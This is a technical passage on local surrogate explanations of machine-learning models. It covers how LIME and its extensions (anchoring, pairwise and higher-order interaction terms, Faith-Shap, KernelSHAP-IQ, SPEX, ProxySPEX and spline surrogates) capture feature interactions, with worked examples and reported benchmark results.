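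One experiment compared LIME with two methods that enforce anchoring, one of which searches for the exact optimum. It used neural networks trained on 16 datasets and explained ten instances from each. Each explanation had five nonzero weights and used 5,000 samples. LIME's surrogate differed from f at the instance in all 160 cases. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1, half the distance between the two class labels.

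On new samples, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact method on 14 of the 16 datasets, but a higher relevance error on 15. On Nomao, its relevance error was 0.405, which is 1.8 times the exact method's 0.225. The median ratio across datasets was 1.3. On the dataset with the most features, LIME's relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error. Anchoring would have guaranteed a ratio of at most 4.8.

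More samples didn't help LIME. On all four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both anchored methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

These results support checking the surrogate's prediction at the instance, but they don't show that interactions caused the gaps. The datasets had up to 1,652 on/off features, so an explanation that lists only five of them leaves out a great deal even if f is additive. For classification, the networks also returned a class label instead of a probability, and the jump between labels itself creates interactions.

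Anchoring doesn't repair an explanation that hides an interaction either. With q = 0.5, forcing the three-feature surrogate to predict the correct value of 0.4 at the instance changes the attributions of features 1 and 2 from 0.05 to −0.01. Part of the correction comes from reducing the attribution of feature 3, the only feature that doesn't interact, from 0.10 to 0.04, although that feature always adds exactly 0.1. R² drops from 0.19 to just below zero.

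## Adding interaction terms to the surrogate

Adding a product such as z₁z₂ to the regression lets the surrogate express an interaction. But the new coefficients are harder to interpret and take more samples to estimate, and three-way interactions distort the pairwise terms much as pairwise interactions distort a linear fit.

### Reading a product term

For AND, where f = z₁z₂, the larger regression reproduces f exactly. The pair term has a coefficient of 1, and the two single-term coefficients, which were q in the linear fit, fall to zero. Each single-term coefficient is now the feature's effect when the other feature is off, so a zero doesn't mean the feature is irrelevant.

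Other ways of coding the features give the same predictions with different coefficients. A common choice is centring, which subtracts the average q from each mark before multiplying:

z₁z₂ = q² + q(z₁ − q) + q(z₂ − q) + (z₁ − q)(z₂ − q)

The single terms then keep their value q from the linear fit. The table lists the coefficients for AND under four codings.

| Coding of each feature | Constant | Each single term | Pair term |
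|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if on, 0 if off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Centred, z − q | q² | q | 1 |
| 1 if removed, 0 if present | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| +1 if on, −1 if off | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A coefficient from such a regression means nothing until the reader knows the coding. For explaining an instance, counting removals is usually the most helpful. The third row says that the output starts at 1, that removing either feature lowers it by 1, and that removing both lowers it by 1 rather than 2. Written this way, the three-feature model used earlier for checking explanations becomes

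f = 0.4 + 0.2r₁ + 0.2r₂ − 0.1r₃ − 0.5r₁r₂

where r is 1 for a removed feature. Here, unlike in LIME's attributions, it is plain that removing feature 1 or feature 2 raises the output.

Numeric inputs work the same way if the regression measures them as differences from the instance's values. For x₁·x₂ at the point (3, 2), the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are then the local slopes, 2 and 3, and the product term has a coefficient of 1. If the inputs are measured from zero instead, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are both 0.

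The choice of coding also affects the fit if the regression has a ridge or Lasso penalty. The uncentred product z₁z₂ is correlated with z₁ (about 0.58 at q = 0.5), so a penalty can move part of the effect from one to the other. The centred product is uncorrelated with both features.

### What the extra terms cost

With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so a regression with a term for each pair has 211 coefficients instead of 21. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 5,051 coefficients, slightly more than the 5,000 samples LIME draws by default, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Triples would add 1,140 terms for 20 features and 161,700 for 100.

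A pair coefficient is also harder to estimate than a single-feature coefficient. With N samples, centred features and a residual of constant standard deviation σ, the typical error is σ/√(Nq(1 − q)) for a single feature and σ/(√N·q(1 − q)) for a pair. To estimate both equally well, the pair needs 4 times as many samples at q = 0.5, 11 times as many at q = 0.9 and about 100 times as many at q = 0.99. Narrow kernels push q towards 1, so regression is a poor way to find interactions when the kernel is narrow.

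Testing many pairs also produces false positives. If f contains no interactions but the fit is noisy for some other reason, the largest of 190 estimated pair coefficients will typically be about 3 standard errors from zero, and the largest of 4,950 about 3.8. A threshold of 2 standard errors is therefore far too lenient. Four queries to f are enough to determine whether a flagged pair interacts at the instance.

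### The same problem one order up

Suppose a model needs three features at once, f = z₁z₂z₃, and the surrogate has single and pair terms but no triple. With independent features, least squares drops the centred triple product and keeps everything else. In the ordinary on/off coding, the result is

g = q³ − q²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + q(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃)

The surrogate gives each pair of features a coefficient of q and each individual feature a coefficient of −q². At q = 0.5, it shows three pair effects of 0.5 and three main effects of −0.25. The model has none of these effects, since no feature ever lowers its output and no two features affect it without the third.

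The explanation's coefficients therefore still depend on the kernel width. At q = 0.9, the pair coefficients are 0.9 and the single-feature coefficients are −0.81. Adding the pair terms raises R² from 0.43 to 0.86 at q = 0.5 and from 0.90 to 0.996 at q = 0.9. As before, the fit is better at q = 0.9, where the missing term is harder to detect.

If f contains only main effects and pairwise interactions, the pair coefficients are the same at every q, so if they change with the kernel width by more than sampling noise, f contains at least one interaction among three or more features.

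### Detecting interactions first

One way to avoid fitting every product is to find the likely interactions first. Mahé, which Tsang and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a small neural network on the same perturbed samples that LIME uses. If the network's weights connect several features strongly to the same hidden unit, the network can combine them there, so Mahé treats them as a candidate interaction and ranks it by the strength of the connections. This can find groups of any size from one trained network, but they aren't guaranteed to be the right ones.

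Mahé then fits LIME's linear model, freezes it, and trains further small networks on the residual, one for each of the top-ranked groups. It stops adding groups when the error on held-out samples no longer improves by more than 10%.

The table gives the average error on test samples for three of the models that Tsang and colleagues explained.

| Model | Linear | One interaction added | All detected interactions |
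|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | 0.101 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Image classifier | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| DNA-binding model | 0.0098 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 |

A fourth model translated English into French, and the surrogate predicted whether the translation would contain "cet", a form of "this" that French uses before certain nouns. Whether "cet" appears depends jointly on "this" and the noun. When comparing a translation that contained "cet" with one that didn't, the surrogate ranked the two in the wrong order 25% of the time, and adding one interaction term cut this to 6%.

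These averages cover only instances where Mahé detected an interaction, which were at least 80% of all instances for every model. But Tsang and colleagues chose the neighbourhood size that was worst for Mahé's full model, so the comparison doesn't entirely favour Mahé.

One example is the phrase "the film is really not so much bad as bland". The linear surrogate had an R² of 0.62. Adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" raised it to 0.75, and adding one among "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 0.92. The method also exposed a mistake in the classifier, which treated the joint effect of "too" and "bad" as positive.

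Freezing the linear part can make the pair score smaller than the second difference. For AND with independent features, the linear attributions stay at q, and the interaction network learns only the residual, which is (1 − q)² at the instance. At q = 0.5, Mahé would display 0.5 for each feature and 0.25 for the pair. With the constant of −0.25, these scores correctly decompose the output, but the pair score is a quarter of the second difference.

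Tsang and colleagues also showed 60 people on Mechanical Turk explanations of sentiment predictions, and asked them to choose between one that included an interaction and one that didn't. Most raters preferred the explanation with the interaction for 65% of the 40 sentences. The reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. This is modest evidence that people prefer explanations with an interaction, but it doesn't show that these explanations help them understand the model better.

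### Regressions with Shapley weights

With a moderate number of features, the surrogate can include every pair, which removes the need for a detection step. Faith-Shap, from Tsai and colleagues, keeps the weighted regression behind kernel SHAP and adds product terms up to a chosen order. They prove that no other weighting gives an index that satisfies the interaction versions of the Shapley axioms. Among other things, these axioms require that features the model ignores get a score of zero and that all the scores add up to the total change in output.

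Faith-Shap's score for a pair averages the pair's coefficient in LIME with pair terms over all keep probabilities q from 0 to 1. The weights are proportional to q(1 − q), so values near 0.5 count most. The older Shapley interaction index weights every q equally. For a four-way AND, a pair scores 0.30 under Faith-Shap and 0.33 under the Shapley interaction index.

The axioms don't remove the problem with missing higher orders. These are the coefficients that different second-order fits assign to z₁z₂z₃.

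| Method | Constant | Each single feature | Each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, q = 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Least squares, q = 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.81 | 0.9 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −0.17 | 0.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Shapley–Taylor, an index that Tsai and colleagues compare with theirs, measures single features against an empty input and assigns whatever is left to the pairs. This can be badly misleading, even though the result looks tidier here. Suppose a team of 11 earns 1 unit per person minus 0.1 for every pair, and a person working alone earns nothing. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.09, which is close to how the payoff was built. Shapley–Taylor gives each person zero, the amount one person earns alone. The whole payoff of 5.5 is then divided among the 55 pairs, so each gets +0.1, which suggests that working together helps.

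Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a language model that classifies the opening two sentences of film reviews. In a review containing "Never forgot", each word scored negative on its own, but the pair scored +0.82. For reviews of 15 words, estimating the pair scores to a set accuracy took 887 queries with Faith-Shap, 2,781 with Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 with the Shapley interaction index. Each method had its own target values, so this comparison shows which scores take fewer queries to estimate, not which describe the model better.

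*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed for the Shapley interaction index by turning it into a series of regressions. The method first fits the ordinary Shapley values, then fits pair terms to the residual with new weights. For AND, the Shapley values are 0.5 each, so they predict 0.5 when only one feature is on, although f is 0. The pair score of 1 corrects this. Finally, the method subtracts half of the pair score from each single-feature score, which leaves coefficients of 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, as in the on/off coding.

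Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this recovers the index for pairs. For larger groups, they rely on a conjecture they checked numerically. The pair scores are fitted to what the Shapley values leave unexplained, so an error in the Shapley values carries over into the pair scores. In tests on models small enough to query every combination of features, the method beat three sampling-based alternatives on house prices and bicycle rentals, and roughly matched the best of them for pairs in a language model.

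In their house-price example, ordinary Shapley values show both longitude and latitude raising the predicted price of a house in San Francisco. When pair terms are included, latitude's own contribution almost disappears, and most of it moves to the combination of the two. That makes sense, because a latitude identifies a city only together with a longitude.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) compared fits of increasing order on several machine-learning tasks, using *shapiq*, a software package that implements these methods. Adding pairwise interactions to the single-feature terms improved the fit greatly. When a function consisted of one interaction among many features, however, the fit stayed poor until the order came close to the number of features in that interaction. Faith-Shap's fit improves with every order when measured under its own weights, but the fit of the other indices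 doesn't always improve.

### Finding a few interactions among many inputs

A prompt to a language model can contain hundreds of words, far too many for a regression on all pairs. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid listing every candidate interaction by assuming that only a few matter.

SPEX uses the ±1 coding from the last row of the first table. Each term is the product of the ±1 values for a set of features, so its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of them are off. Any function of n on/off features is a weighted sum of 2ⁿ such terms, called its Fourier expansion. SPEX searches for the large coefficients as follows.

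1. Query f on a structured batch of samples, chosen so that the 2ⁿ coefficients collapse into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one.
2. Repeat the batch with a fixed set of features flipped in every sample. A coefficient changes sign if its term includes an odd number of the flipped features.
3. Do this for many different sets. The pattern of sign changes identifies the features in the term, much as a receiver decodes a message from a noisy signal. SPEX takes its flips from an error-correcting code, so it tolerates some wrong signs.
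4. Subtract each identified term from the sums and search again, since this may leave another large coefficient on its own.

The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but it is large even when there are few features. Kang and colleagues used 21,504 queries for 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. With 14 features or fewer, querying every combination would take fewer queries, at most 16,384.

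They compared surrogates on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two. The table shows the average R² on new samples in which each feature was on with probability 0.5. A dash means there were too many terms to fit.

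| Input | LIME | Pairs | Up to triples | Up to four-way | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |
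| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |

The ordinary regressions do about as well as SPEX where they are feasible. SPEX has the advantage on long inputs, where it can also be more compact than a linear model. For the longest reviews, it used about 82 terms on average, fewer than one for every twelve words, and fitted better than LIME. The interactions in the reviews don't come from converting scores to probabilities, because the output was the classifier's score before that conversion.

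In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way term was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also examined a reworded trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, that GPT-4o mini got wrong 92% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a harmful four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model had over-learned the standard version of the puzzle.

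Fourier coefficients need translating before they can be interpreted. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average second difference at q = 0.5, and an AND of three features appears as eight terms, including the constant. Converting the coefficients to on/off products is straightforward, but it can multiply an error in a five-way coefficient by 32.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries about tenfold by using a further regularity. Removing one feature from a large Fourier term usually leaves another large term. For 20 inputs from each of two tasks, more than 80% of the terms formed this way were also among the largest. ProxySPEX therefore fits gradient-boosted trees, which build up combinations one feature at a time, to the model's outputs on random samples. It then computes the trees' Fourier terms exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 terms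 were enough to match the full set.

Part of this regularity comes from the coding. In ±1 coding, an AND of three features has equally large coefficients on all its subsets, so any model built from ANDs and ORs will look hierarchical. An exclusive OR doesn't, because it has a pair term but no single terms. At q = 0.5 the first split on either of its inputs gains nothing, so the trees can easily miss it, just as LIME's feature selection does. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do worse on non-hierarchical functions. SPEX doesn't favor smaller terms, which is a reason to accept its extra queries when a model might contain a pure exclusive OR.

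### Splines, trees and kernels

A surrogate can also capture interactions without an explicit list of products. Whether the explanation then names them depends on its form.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* presents HF-LIME, which fits splines made of hinge functions such as max(0, x₁ − t). These are zero up to a threshold and then rise linearly. Hinges on single inputs can represent only curvature, but if the user allows products of hinges on different inputs, the surrogate can also represent interactions, and each product shows which inputs are involved.

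Across five datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's average error was 64.8% below LIME's. Most of that improvement probably doesn't come from the splines, because LEMON, which draws its samples from the same kind of ball around the instance but fits a linear surrogate, already had an error 47% below LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% below LEMON's, which is the fairer measure of what the splines add.

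The LIME baseline also looks unusually weak. At the widest kernel on the wine data, its typical error in predicting a naive Bayes classifier's probabilities was 0.85. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. LIME's surrogate was probably tested on samples quite unlike those that determined its coefficients. Because the paper measures only the error, it doesn't show whether the spline products correspond to real interactions in the classifiers.

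A path in a decision tree can test two features even when their effects are additive, so the path alone doesn't establish an interaction. For example, a tree needs the path "contains 'not' and contains 'bad'" to represent the additive function z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ mark the presence of each word. Its four leaves are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which have a second difference of zero. An interaction would make the second difference nonzero. For a forest or a boosted ensemble, ProxySPEX's extraction step makes the equivalent comparison across thousands of leaves.

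Kernel surrogates predict f at a new point from its values at similar sampled points. They can fit almost any smooth interaction, but like neural network surrogates, they have no coefficient for a pair of features. By themselves, both kinds of surrogate improve the fit without showing which features interact. Both can still help find interacting pairs, because computing second differences on the surrogate requires no queries to f. Checking whether each leading pair also interacts in f then takes four queries.

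### When a linear surrogate is enough

Twenty attributions fit on a screen, and most readers can make some sense of them. Adding the 190 pairwise interactions, whose signs depend on how the features are coded, produces a list that is not obviously an explanation. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both list the difficulty of interpreting interactions as a limitation of their methods. Showing the linear attributions with one or two large interactions is a reasonable compromise, and is roughly what the Mechanical Turk users saw.

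The other constraint is how many queries can be run. With a budget of 8n·log₂n queries, or about 5,300 for 100 features, Butler and colleagues found that the Lasso identified influential features at least as well as SPEX on three of four datasets. Some queries also take far more compute than a call to a language model. Attributing a prediction to individual training examples requires training a new model without some of those examples for each query, and most methods for this task ignore interactions.

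Some models are also close to additive over the changes that matter. A common use of linear surrogates is attributing a language model's answer to the sources in its context. ContextCite does this by fitting a Lasso with one coefficient per source. If the answer comes from a single passage, the output depends on one feature, so a linear surrogate can fit it well.

A user should measure the linear surrogate's fit before assuming that the model is close to additive. On HotpotQA, LIME's R² was between 0.38 and 0.53, around the 0.43 that a linear surrogate achieves for a three-way AND at q = 0.5. That is roughly what one would expect from questions that need up to three sentences at once. HotpotQA was designed to require such combinations, so other questions may well be closer to additive.

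A poor fit matters less if the only question is which sources the model used, because the three sources in such an AND still rank highest. But someone predicting whether deleting an unreliable source would change the answer also needs to know whether the model requires all three or only one, and the linear attributions can't show that.

### Choosing the order

Whether to add interaction terms depends mainly on the error left by a simpler surrogate and on the number of features. The first step is to fit a linear surrogate in a neighbourhood that covers the changes of interest and measure its error on new samples. The linear surrogate is enough if that error is too small to affect any decision and the second differences among the leading features are also small. With numeric inputs, it helps to account for curvature by recoding single features before adding product terms, which may otherwise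 pick up some of it.

If the linear surrogate's error is too large and there are at most about 14 on/off features, you can query the model on every combination. This gives all the interactions exactly, and the explanation can show the few largest. With up to about 30 features, you can fit a surrogate with all pairwise interactions, which takes at most 466 coefficients and a few thousand queries. Pairwise terms are enough if this surrogate's error on new samples is small and the pair coefficients stay the same when the kernel width changes.

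With more features, or if pairs still leave a large error, a sparse higher-order method is a better choice. ProxySPEX needs fewer queries than SPEX and suits cases where interactions are likely to come with effects of their smaller subsets, as they do for AND and OR. SPEX makes more sense when tens of thousands of queries are feasible and a pure exclusive OR is a real possibility. If the error remains large, no short list of terms describes f in that neighbourhood, and it is better to choose a few changes that matter to the user and report what f does for each.
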